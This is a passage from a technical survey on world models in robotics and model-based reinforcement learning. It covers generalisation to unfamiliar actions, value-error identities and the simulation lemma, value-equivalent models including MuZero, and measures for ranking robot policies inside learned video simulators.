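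All six models trained on expert demonstrations did worse when the actions weren't the expert's. The path error, which combines position and rotation, rose by 0.010 to 0.035 metres, and the share of visually faulty videos rose by 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points. Some videos had no visible faults but showed a different motion from the one commanded.

Training on a wider range of actions for the same number of updates reduced every model's path error, by 21% to 47%. The added data included the same kinds of action as the test, so this is stronger evidence that broader coverage helps than that the models can handle new kinds of action. Chen and colleagues also trained one model directly on the difference between two branches from the same start, which lowered its path error on ten tasks from 0.0204 to 0.0176.

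Across all 14 trained models in their published scores, LPIPS and path error have a correlation of 0.97, so the models with more accurate images also followed the actions more closely. Image accuracy was informative here because the true images came from carrying out the same commands, including unusual ones, and a picture of the wrong motion therefore counted as an error. Image error on expert recordings alone lacks this advantage.

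### Familiar parts in new combinations

Untried actions often appear in the training data, but in different situations. In the Push-T training data, an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a model may predict movement towards the block whatever action it is given. Nam and colleagues designed the AnyGoal benchmark to detect this by testing familiar positions and actions in rare combinations. They trained models on expert data for four tasks and tested them on eight variants with new goals, after checking statistically that each main variable stayed within its training range.

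They tested five models that take images as input and three that take the true state. The table shows one model of each kind and gives its error over five environment steps as a multiple of its error on the training task.

| Task | LeWorldModel error | LeWorldModel success | State-based model error | State-based model success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 1 | 85% | 1 | 93% |
| Reach a corner without touching the block | 1.4 | 27% | 1.2 | 100% |
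| Push the block onto the target, turned round | 8.0 | 46% | 476 | 71% |
| Push the block away from the target | 4.8 | 57% | 52 | 81% |
| Move a cube (training task) | 1 | 31% | 1 | 30% |
| Move the arm but not the cube | 22.5 | 7% | 14 | 95% |
| Grasp the cube by its edges | 1.7 | 27% | 940 | 19% |

The state-based model predicted well when the arm or agent moved freely and less well when it had to handle an object. The huge error ratios make the loss of accuracy look larger than it was, because the original errors were close to zero. On Push-T, the model's squared error was 0.000005, so even a 476-fold increase brings it only to about 0.002.

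Success rates also depend on how hard each task is. Moving the arm without the cube is easier than moving the cube, which probably explains why the state-based model's success tripled while its error rose 14-fold. Comparing models on the same task is more reliable than comparing results across tasks.

On the task of reaching a corner, LeWorldModel's error rose by only 40%, but its success rate fell from 85% to 27%. The task was feasible, since the state-based model always succeeded with the same planning method. One explanation is that a new combination of familiar positions produces an unfamiliar image, which the model may encode incorrectly. This can't explain DriftWorld's result on a navigation task where only the agent's position changed, because the images stayed familiar. DriftWorld, which generates images, had an error about a hundredth as large as on its training task, yet its planning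 success fell from 90% to 73%.

Training a model to preserve information about the action seems to help with free movement. The Sensorimotor World Model has the same network design as LeWorldModel, but it is also trained to recover the action from consecutive latent states. Its success rate stayed at 85% on the corner task but fell to 32% on the turned-block task, below LeWorldModel's 46%. The two models also receive different numbers of past images, so the training objective may not be the only cause of the difference in results.

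Nam and colleagues also gave LeWorldModel different actions in the same state. Its internal response was weaker in regions where the experts tended to act alike, as you would expect if it had partly learned the experts' habits. They note that a weak response isn't necessarily wrong. The test did not compare the model's response with the true effect of each action.

The results for free movement suggest that a model may not need data on every combination. In the heater example, one record of heating with the window closed would give $c = 5$ and therefore $b = -10$. The model could then correctly predict 10 degrees for the missing case, because the two effects add up. If an open window also made the heater less effective, three cases would not determine the fourth. The same problem arises with contact, because the effect of a push depends on where the hand touches the object.

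### More expert data or different data

A model trained mostly on successful demonstrations may predict success whatever the command. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a real robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the model's video showed a clean lift.

Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, measure how much a model gains from knowing the action:

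$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot \mid s)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of next states and $\hat p$ is the model's. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the expected loss in log score from using the model's distribution instead of the true one. The first term averages the model's predictions over the actions the policy might take.

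They prove that the score can't exceed the information the action carries about the next state once the present state is known. In the heater example with a visible window, this ceiling is 0 under the original controller, because the window already determines the action. It is 0.20 if the controller picks its action by coin toss one time in ten, and 0.69 if it always does. The proof applies when the score and the ceiling are measured under the same policy. If the ceiling is low, the expert's data therefore can't show much about whether a model uses the action. A model trained on such data could still respond correctly elsewhere if it generalised well.

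In a navigation task small enough to check every state and action, the score correlated at 0.979 with the model's overall accuracy. Part of this correlation is built in, because the score subtracts the model's own prediction error.

Their Push-T experiment is stronger evidence that the variety of the data matters. They tested models on episodes from a weak policy and measured the share of the moving arm's pixels that each model predicted correctly. Increasing the number of expert episodes from about 3,000 to 300,000 raised this share only from 0.267 to 0.275. Adding 500 specially collected episodes to the 3,000 raised it to 0.485. The policy that collected them earned a reward for transitions whose outcome made it easier to tell which action had caused them, and for reaching states that the existing data rarely contained. Adding 500 episodes of recovery from mistakes instead raised the share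 only to 0.272.

The model with the 500 added episodes did worse, however, when a policy pushed the block away from its target. It predicted 20.1% of the block's pixels correctly, against 28.2% for the model with 300,000 expert episodes. The model had learned more from the added episodes about how commands move the arm than about how the arm moves the block.

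## Accuracy measured by effect on value

A model that predicts how commands move the arm, but not how the arm moves the block, is of little use for a task that rewards moving the block, though it may be enough for a task that rewards only the arm's movement. Its state and pixel errors are the same for both tasks because they don't depend on the reward. A policy's value does depend on the reward, so one can also judge a model by its value error, which is the policy's value inside the model minus its value in the environment.

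### An exact formula for value error

Let $p$ be the environment's transition distribution and $\hat p$ the model's, and suppose that both use the same known rewards. A policy's value in a state is the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. This holds for the value in the environment, $v^\pi$, and for the value in the model, $\hat v^\pi$. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards:

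$$\hat v^\pi(s) - v^\pi(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}\,\hat v^\pi(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\,v^\pi(s')\Big]$$

Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\,\hat v^\pi(s')$ splits the right-hand side into a new error and a carried error, much as in a rollout. The new error is $\gamma$ times the average over actions of

$$\delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\hat v^\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\hat v^\pi(s')\big]$$

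which is the model's value averaged over the predicted next states, minus the same value function averaged over the actual ones. The carried error is $\gamma$ times the value error at the next real state. Splitting that in the same way, over and over, leaves only new errors:

$$\hat v^\pi(s_0) - v^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The states and actions here come from running the policy in the real environment. Its occupancy, $d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t=s, a_t=a)$, measures how often it visits each state and action, with later visits discounted and the total scaled to 1. In terms of occupancy, the sum becomes

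$$\hat v^\pi(s_0) - v^\pi(s_0) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[\delta(s,a)\big]$$

*Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2018) builds its error bounds on this kind of step-by-step expansion. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, where the value error is the sum of the $\delta$ terms.

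A wrong prediction therefore adds no error to the value estimate if the policy never visits that state and action, or if the predicted and actual next states have the same value. Errors can also cancel. If $\delta$ is +2 on half of the policy's visits and −2 on the other half, the value error is zero, so an accurate value for one policy from one starting state is weak evidence about the individual predictions.

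The identity also has a reversed form, which takes states from the model's own rollouts and uses the true value function in place of the model's. This form helps when nobody can run the policy in the real environment. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) uses it to learn from fixed records how to take patients off devices that support the heart. The true value function is unknown, so the method bounds the largest difference that any plausible value function could produce. Subtracting this bound from the model's rewards gives a cautious estimate of the policy's real value.

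### What an ordinary one-step error guarantees

Since $\delta$ is in units of reward, measuring states in centimetres instead of metres does not change it. Luo and colleagues show that a loss built on such value differences stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the states, so an encoder's arbitrary scale does not affect it. This invariance does not extend to a collapsed encoder, which maps different states to the same representation and so is not one-to-one.

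Ordinary one-step error can still guarantee a small value error if the value function is smooth. Suppose the model's value never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance between states. For deterministic dynamics with transition function $T$ and a model $f$, Luo and colleagues prove that

$$\big|\hat v^\pi - v^\pi\big| \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big\|f(s,a) - T(s,a)\big\|$$

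If $\gamma = 0.99$, the model's predictions miss by a millimetre on average, and the value changes by at most 2 per metre, then the value error is at most 0.2. Near a cliff edge, where the value might drop by 100 within a millimetre, the same average miss gives a bound of 9,900. The bound holds only if the error is averaged over the states that the evaluated policy visits, but held-out data usually come from a different policy. It uses the distance between predicted and actual states, not the squared distance, and Luo and colleagues found that training on the distance led to significantly better control than training on the squared error.

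### The simulation lemma

When states are separate categories, or values can jump, a more suitable measure of transition error is total variation, the largest gap between the model's and the environment's probabilities for any set of next states. Suppose it never exceeds $e$, as in the earlier uniform bound, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Values then lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the worst case, the model moves a probability of $e$ from the least valuable next state to the most valuable, so $|\delta|$ is at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. Putting this into the identity gives

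$$\big|\hat v^\pi - v^\pi\big| \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.01$, the bound is 99. Values can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for a model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step. Reducing the bound to 1 would require an $e$ of about 0.0001. Reward errors are much less serious, since a reward that is off by 0.01 at every step changes the value by at most 1.

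Part of the problem is the proof. It counts another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, which comes to 200% after 200 steps, although the true and predicted distributions still overlap by at least 13% at that point. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, keep track of the overlap and obtain

$$\big|\hat v^\pi - v^\pi\big| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

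which is 49.75 for the same numbers. No better bound of this kind is possible. In their worst case, the environment stays forever in a state that pays 1 per step, while the model predicts a 1% chance per step of falling into a state that pays nothing ever again. The true value is 100 and the model's value is 50.25. Here $\delta$ is −0.5025, and multiplying by 99 gives the value error of −49.75, as the identity requires.

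A model with a 1% transition error can therefore be wrong by half of the possible value. Predicting the value error more closely requires knowing which next states received the misplaced probability. The survey also gives a version of the lemma that uses the average error on the recorded data instead of the largest error anywhere, but this version adds a term for the difference between the evaluated policy and the one that collected the data.

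### Two rooms and a rare loss

Suppose a robot goes through a door that always leads to the left-hand room, while its model always predicts the right-hand room. Each room has a charger that gives a reward of 1 per step while the robot stays on it. The transition error at the door is 1, the largest possible. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, both rooms have a value of 100 under a policy that stays on the charger, so $\delta$ and the value error are both zero.

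The result depends on the policy. A policy that stays on the charger in the left-hand room but does nothing in the right-hand room has a value of 99 at the door in reality and 0 in the model. The difference of 99 is exactly the largest error that Lobel and Parr's bound allows for $e = 1$.

Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 5, but one trip in 100 ends in a fall that subtracts 1,000. A model that leaves out the fall has a transition error of only 0.01. It values the trip at 5, but the true value is $5 - 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = -5$. This value error of 10 is large enough to make a trip with negative value look worth taking.

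The log score can reveal such a fault with fewer trips than value error. The return from a single trip has a standard deviation of about 100, so estimating the true average with a standard error of 1 takes about 9,900 real trips. The log score becomes infinite as soon as one fall appears in the test data, although there is a 37% chance that 100 recorded trips contain no falls.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, ran a similar test with a simulated cart. A small reward lay to the left and a larger one to the right, beyond an impassable wall. The model was an exact copy of the simulator with the wall removed. With the wall at its farthest position, only 0.24% of random test runs touched it, so 100 such runs would all miss it with probability $(1-0.0024)^{100}$, or 79%. A planner that used the model drove into the wall in every episode and lost nearly all the attainable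 reward. Omitting the wall caused only a tiny error under the random policy, whose occupancy at the wall was close to zero, but it was ruinous for the planner because its occupancy there was high.

### Systems that feedback makes alike

Control engineers have their own example of models that disagree about transitions but agree about results. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* takes it from a textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray. One system is stable and the other is unstable:

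$$\dot y = -y + 100u \qquad \text{and} \qquad \dot y = y + 100u$$

Starting from $y = 0$ with a constant input $u = 1$, the stable system reaches 99 after 5 time units and levels off at 100. The unstable one reaches about 14,700 in the same time and keeps growing.

Now let a controller set $u = r - y$, where $r$ is the target. The equations become

$$\dot y = 100r - 101y \qquad \text{and} \qquad \dot y = 100r - 99y$$

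Both systems now settle within a fraction of a time unit, the stable one at $0.99r$ and the unstable one at $1.01r$. If the reward is the negative squared distance from the target, the policy has nearly the same value in both, so either system would serve as a model of the other for estimating that value. This is a stronger version of the earlier rollout example, in which feedback cut the 50-step error from 1.16 to 0.0025.

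Systems that behave similarly in open loop can behave differently under feedback. JuliaControl adds two short lags, of 0.025 time units each, to the stable system. The response to a constant input hardly changes, and with some measurement noise the two systems would be very hard to tell apart. But under the feedback $u = r - y$, the lagged system becomes unstable. Reducing the feedback to a fifth of its strength makes it stable again, so how much the difference between the two systems matters depends on the controller.

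The gap metric and its variant, the $\nu$-gap, measure how differently two linear systems can behave under feedback, on a scale from 0 to 1. According to MathWorks, a value near 0 means that any controller that stabilises one system also stabilises the other, with a similar closed-loop response. The $\nu$-gap is 0.02 between the stable and unstable systems and 0.89 between the stable system and its lagged version. Another standard measure, the $H_\infty$ norm of the difference between two systems, ranks these two pairs in the opposite order. The norm is the largest response of the difference at any frequency, which is 4.8 for the stable system and its lagged version, but it is infinite by definition when the difference is unstable, as it is for the stable and unstable pair. De Does and Schumacher, in *Interpretations of the Gap Topology*, describe the gap's notion of closeness as the weakest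 one under which closed-loop behaviour changes continuously with the system.

The gap metric doesn't depend on a particular reward, so it can't be used to identify differences that are harmless for one task only. It also varies with how strongly the input acts. If we replace 100 with 1 in both equations, the same controller gives $\dot y = r - 2y$ and $\dot y = r$. The first system settles at half the target and the second grows without limit.

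### Training a model on value

If only $\delta$ matters, one can train the model to make it small. A value-aware loss replaces the distance between states with a difference in value:

$$\mathcal{L}(s,a) = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}\big[V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[V(s')\big]\Big)^2$$

Here $V$ is the agent's current estimate of the value function. The main argument for such a loss is that networks have limited capacity. Suppose the delivery robot also passes a screen that shows one of two pictures, according to a rule that a model could learn, but a small network can learn only the screen or the risk of a fall. One model predicts the screen perfectly but puts the chance of a fall at 0.1% instead of 1%. A second model gives the correct chance of a fall but assigns even odds to the two pictures. Compared with a perfect model, the average log score is worse by 0.014 for the first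 and by 0.69 for the second. Training on likelihood would therefore select the first model, even though its value error is 9 and the second model's is zero.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a definition. The Bellman operator of a policy updates any function $v$ of the state by looking one step ahead:

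$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if its Bellman operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ and the environment's Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ satisfy $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v$ for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. "The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" proves that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one.

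### How the acceptable models run out

For each state, every pair of a policy and a function adds one equation that the model must satisfy. Suppose a state has two actions and three possible next states: the left-hand room, the right-hand room and the stairs. The model then has four free probabilities, two for each action, since the three probabilities after an action must sum to 1. The table shows how many remain free under these equations, provided no policy or function repeats information from the others.

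| Policies | Functions | Probabilities still free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

If the only function assigns 10 to both rooms and 0 to the stairs, the model must get the probability of the stairs right but can divide the rest between the rooms in any way. If a second function assigns the rooms different values, the model must get that division right too. If the only policy always takes the same action, the model can predict anything for the other action.

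For an environment with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, Grimm and colleagues prove that $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave at most

$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big)$$

free dimensions. This reaches zero when $m = |\mathcal{A}|$ and $k = |\mathcal{S}|$, and only the true transition probabilities remain. (The table needs one function fewer because it also uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1.) Functions that are weighted sums of earlier ones add nothing.

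However, a planner doesn't need every possible function. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that each policy in a chosen set have the same value function in the model as in the environment. Many models can meet this condition even if the set contains every policy. For example, if the background of an image doesn't affect any policy's value, the model can give it any dynamics. If a model meets the condition for every deterministic policy, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. Leaving out even one deterministic policy can break this guarantee, because it might be the only optimal policy.

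The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The model that confuses the two rooms fails it because of the policy that charges only on the left. But a planner using that model would still choose to charge in either room.

*VPFlow* (2026) applies a looser version of the idea to learning to reach goals from recorded data. It treats two predicted states as interchangeable if the learned value function gives them the same value for the current goal. This makes prediction easier, but the method's success then depends on how accurate the value function is.

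### MuZero's model put to the test

MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known system of this type. It encodes an observation into a latent state and trains its transition model to support predictions of rewards, values and its own choices of action, without reconstructing images. It plans by searching a tree of possible action sequences. A network called the policy prior directs the search towards actions that the agent already tends to choose. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under mild assumptions, lowering MuZero's loss also lowers an upper limit on how far the model departs from proper value equivalence.

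In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) checked how close trained models come to that ideal. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and a deterministic Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. They then compared the discounted rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with those the environment gave. Errors were close to zero for short sequences but grew steadily up to the longest ones tested, which were 10 steps for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 for Breakout. The errors grew even when the actions came from the agent's own policy, which had generated the training data.

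The models were less accurate on unfamiliar behaviour. He et al. ranked all possible sequences of 8 actions in Cart Pole, and of 4 in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose them, and found larger errors on less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors on the policies that the same agent learned later. This limits how much planning can help, because a search can't identify a better policy if the model gets that policy's value wrong.

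They then removed the policy prior, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising. Planning still worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior restored, planning did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. In another Cart Pole test, the prior kept the search on action sequences where the model's error was smaller.

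To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random rollouts in the model, which made the search harder than usual. They also didn't test a model trained on images in the same way. The results therefore don't show that value-based training caused the poor generalisation, which also affects models trained to predict states. But they show that a value-based loss doesn't by itself produce a value-equivalent model, and that MuZero's strong play is poor evidence that its model can evaluate an arbitrary policy.

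### Losses that favour a wrong model

Even with unlimited data, the usual way of computing a value-aware loss can select the wrong model. The definition compares two averages, but training normally compares one sampled prediction $\hat s'$ with one recorded next state $s'$. The expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big(V(\hat s') - V(s')\big)^2 = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}V - \mathbb{E}_{p}V\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(V) + \mathrm{Var}_{p}(V)$$

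The last term is the same for every model, but the middle term penalises a model for predicting more than one outcome. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) calls such a loss uncalibrated because a wrong model can have a lower loss than the true one.

Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The true distribution has an expected loss of $0 + 25 + 25 = 50$. A model that always predicts a state worth 7 has an expected loss of only $4 + 0 + 25 = 29$, although its average value is off by 2. This is the same mistake as scoring the earlier coin by a single sample, with values in place of states. The fix is to draw several samples from the model, estimate the variance of their values and subtract it from the loss. The true distribution then scores 25, and the wrong model still scores 29.

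MuZero-style training uses the same loss to train the value function, which causes a further problem. Suppose a perfect model samples the state worth 0 when the environment went to the state worth 10. The loss then pulls the estimated value of the sampled state towards 10. Since the model's sample is independent of the environment's, both states end up with an estimated value of about 5. Voelcker and colleagues found no simple correction for this and recommend training the value function with a separate loss.

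Neither problem arises with deterministic models, which most MuZero-style agents use. A deterministic model can give the right expected value even in a random environment. If the expected value is 5 and state values vary continuously between 0 and 10, some state is worth exactly 5, and the model can predict that state. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model exists under general continuity conditions, at least for a single step. The predicted state may never occur as a real next state, so the model can get every transition wrong while still predicting the right value.

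In tests on 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss gave the lowest value error except where transitions were nearly deterministic. On simulated robots, the correction clearly improved control of a humanoid with the MuZero-style loss, but made less difference for a dog. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks even though the simulator is deterministic, so a model can improve control without matching the true transitions more closely.

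### When the rewards change

A model that leaves out whatever doesn't affect current values may make errors that matter once the rewards change. Suppose someone leaves a parcel worth 50 in the left-hand room. A robot whose model confuses the rooms will predict that it will find nothing there when it goes through the door. If the model predicted the rooms correctly, only the reward would need updating.

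An agent whose model learns to predict observations can still fail to adapt when rewards change. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) tested adaptation in environments with two end points. The agent first learns that one gives a reward of 4 and the other a reward of 2. The first reward then drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around that end point, which it can't leave without ending the episode. The transitions stay the same, so a good model should let the agent work out that it should now head for the other end point from almost everywhere outside the zone. An earlier study had found that MuZero failed at this. PlaNet and its relative DreamerV2 also adapted poorly, although both learn by reconstructing images.

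Experiments on a small grid suggest why. Three model-based methods learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted when the task changed. One of the failures had the same kind of one-step model as the successful method, but it updated the value of only the state it was in, so values in the rest of the grid never reflected the change. The other predicted two steps ahead from a single action, so its predictions assumed that the old policy would choose the second action. Only the two-step method failed because of what its model predicted. Wan and colleagues think that MuZero fails to adapt partly because of how it updates values, so its failure doesn't prove that its transitions were wrong.

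Training on many rewards can reduce the harm from ignoring parts of the environment. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) study when an agent's values determine the true transitions. In a corridor of five cells with $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a cell at distance $d$ from the goal is worth $0.9^d$. If the goal is in the middle, the cells on either side of it are both worth 0.9, so their values don't identify which one an action leads to. If the goal is at the left end, every cell has a different value, so the values for that goal alone are enough to identify the next cell. This works only if the transitions are deterministic. With random transitions, an expected value of 0.9 for the next cell could mean certain arrival in the second cell, or a 47% chance of the first and a 53% chance of the third.

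Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic environment, the values for one reward function are enough to determine the transitions, unless some states have equal value. With random transitions, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. In practice, fewer were enough. On a grid of four rooms, they recovered the transitions almost perfectly from the values for one goal when movement was deterministic, four goals when wind disturbed it, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. For a simulated two-jointed arm, they recovered a model from an agent trained to reach only four positions. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at reaching target speeds, which the original agent had never been rewarded for. Accurate values for a varied set of rewards can therefore be good evidence of accurate transitions, but each added reward reduces what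 the model can safely leave out.

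## Ranking policies inside the model

A robot's success rate at a task is also a value, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and no discounting, so an evaluator can measure a model's value error directly. The evaluator runs several fixed policies, usually networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on the real robot from a set of starting scenes. The evaluator then gives the model the first images of similar or identical scenes, and each policy acts on the images the model generates. Someone scores every real and simulated run as a success or a failure, and the evaluator compares each policy's two success rates. A developer who only has to choose between policies needs the model to rank them correctly, even if its success rates are inexact.

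### Four measures of agreement

Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $\hat R_i$ its rate in the model. The absolute error in success rate, averaged over $n$ policies, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\hat R_i - R_i\big|$$

If the policies face several tasks, one should take the absolute difference for each task before averaging. Otherwise, a policy that the model overrates by 20 points on one task and underrates by 20 on another has an error of zero. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) averages the per-task absolute differences in a test of four policies that open and close drawers. Its model had an error of 15.1 percentage points, and four other models had errors of 20.6 to 42.1.

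The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(\hat R_i-\bar{\hat R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2\,\sum_i(\hat R_i-\bar{\hat R})^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages over the policies. It equals 1 whenever the points $(R_i, \hat R_i)$ lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope and height. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the order is right.

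Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) weights each mistake in the order by how much it matters in reality:

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(\hat R_i<\hat R_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

For each policy, one takes the largest difference in real performance between it and any policy that the model wrongly ranks above or below it. The score is the average of these differences over all policies, and a perfect ranking scores 0.

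The table shows all four measures for four invented policies. Model 1 scores every policy 20 points too high, while model 2 makes small errors that reverse the order of the best two.

| | Real | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 100% | 74% |
| Policy B | 70% | 90% | 76% |
| Policy C | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Policy D | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Mean absolute error | | 20 points | 3 points |
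| Pearson correlation | | 1 | 0.99 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1 | 0.8 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.05 |

Model 1 is better for choosing among the policies, but it is a poor guide to whether policy D is good enough to use at all. A developer using model 2 would choose B over A and lose 10 percentage points of real success. If A's real success rate were only 71%, ranking B above A would hardly matter. The MMRV would fall to 0.005, but the Spearman correlation would still be 0.8.

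### Weak policies that look too good

ProWorld is a video model that generates several camera views together with the robot's joint positions, and feeds both back to the policy. In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran three policies on four tasks, for a total of 12 policy-task pairs. Success rates in ProWorld's generated runs and in real runs had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 and a Spearman correlation of 0.94. The Pearson correlation was 0.33 for CtrlWorld and 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano. With 12 points, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.83 to 0.99 for ProWorld and 0.16 to 0.90 for Cosmos, so ProWorld's lead over Cosmos is less certain than its lead over CtrlWorld. The real success rates are also noisy, because the 200 real runs average about 17 per pair.

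Models trained mostly on successes may predict a successful lift after a missed grasp. To prevent this in ProWorld, Wang and colleagues replayed successful runs in a physics simulator with the arm slightly displaced, and kept the replays in which the gripper failed to lift the object. These simulated failures made up a tenth of the data in the last round of training before the comparison.

Adding failure data raised the Pearson correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95, which could easily be chance. The best-fit line changed more, from $y = 0.76x + 18.41$ to $y = 0.82x + 10.53$, where $x$ is the real success rate and $y$ the generated one, both in per cent. For a policy that always fails, the first line gives a success rate of 18% and the second 11%. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, they give 87% and 84%. The failure data reduced the overestimation of weak policies but led the model to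 underrate strong ones slightly more.

The correlation barely changes with this improvement because it does not measure the slope or height of the line. If every point lay exactly on the first line, the correlation would be 1, even though a policy that never succeeds would seem to succeed almost one time in five. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes the same pattern in a different baseline model, whose line was $0.919x + 0.087$ with rates as fractions. Most of the overestimate came from weak policies, whose failed grasps the model showed as completed tasks.

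### What else a high correlation can hide

A model can achieve a high correlation over policy-task pairs by predicting which tasks are hard, without predicting which policies are better. Suppose two policies succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task, and 20% and 10% on a hard one. A model predicts 80% and 90% on the easy task, and 10% and 20% on the hard one. It ranks the policies wrongly on both tasks, yet the Pearson correlation over the four pairs is 0.96.

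The correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. If the model's errors are unrelated to the real rates and have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is about 0.95 when the real rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, and about 0.45 when they have a standard deviation of 5 points. A model that can separate very bad policies from excellent ones may therefore help little in choosing between two good ones.

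Results for PiL-World, another video model, show how far correlation and absolute error can diverge. In *PiL-World*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) tested one policy on three tasks with a two-armed robot, starting each imagined run from the same state as a real one.

| Task | Real | PiL-World | CtrlWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cubes | 83.3% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| Stacking bowls | 96.7% | 92.5% | 24.1% |
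| Stacking blocks | 50.0% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

PiL-World's average error was 12.0 points and CtrlWorld's was 63.2, but both models ranked the three tasks correctly. Even CtrlWorld's rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, though three tasks are too few for that correlation to mean much. In a larger comparison that included several training stages of the policy, PiL-World's correlation was 0.94.

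Both models underrated the policy here, whereas ProWorld overrated weak ones. Other studies are also split. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found that pretrained models tend to underestimate policies, while both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks look easier than they were. No standard correction, such as subtracting 10 points, would therefore work for every model. A model can err either way because a generated video may repair a bad grasp or lose the object after a good one. In PiL-World's block-stacking videos, the first obvious fault, such as a vanishing object, appeared on average 43% of the way through.

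### Gemini's robot policies in a simulator built on Veo

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the largest set of real trials among these studies. The team adapted Veo 2 to predict what four cameras would see as a two-armed robot moved. They compared eight versions of one policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged each eight-second episode. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower.

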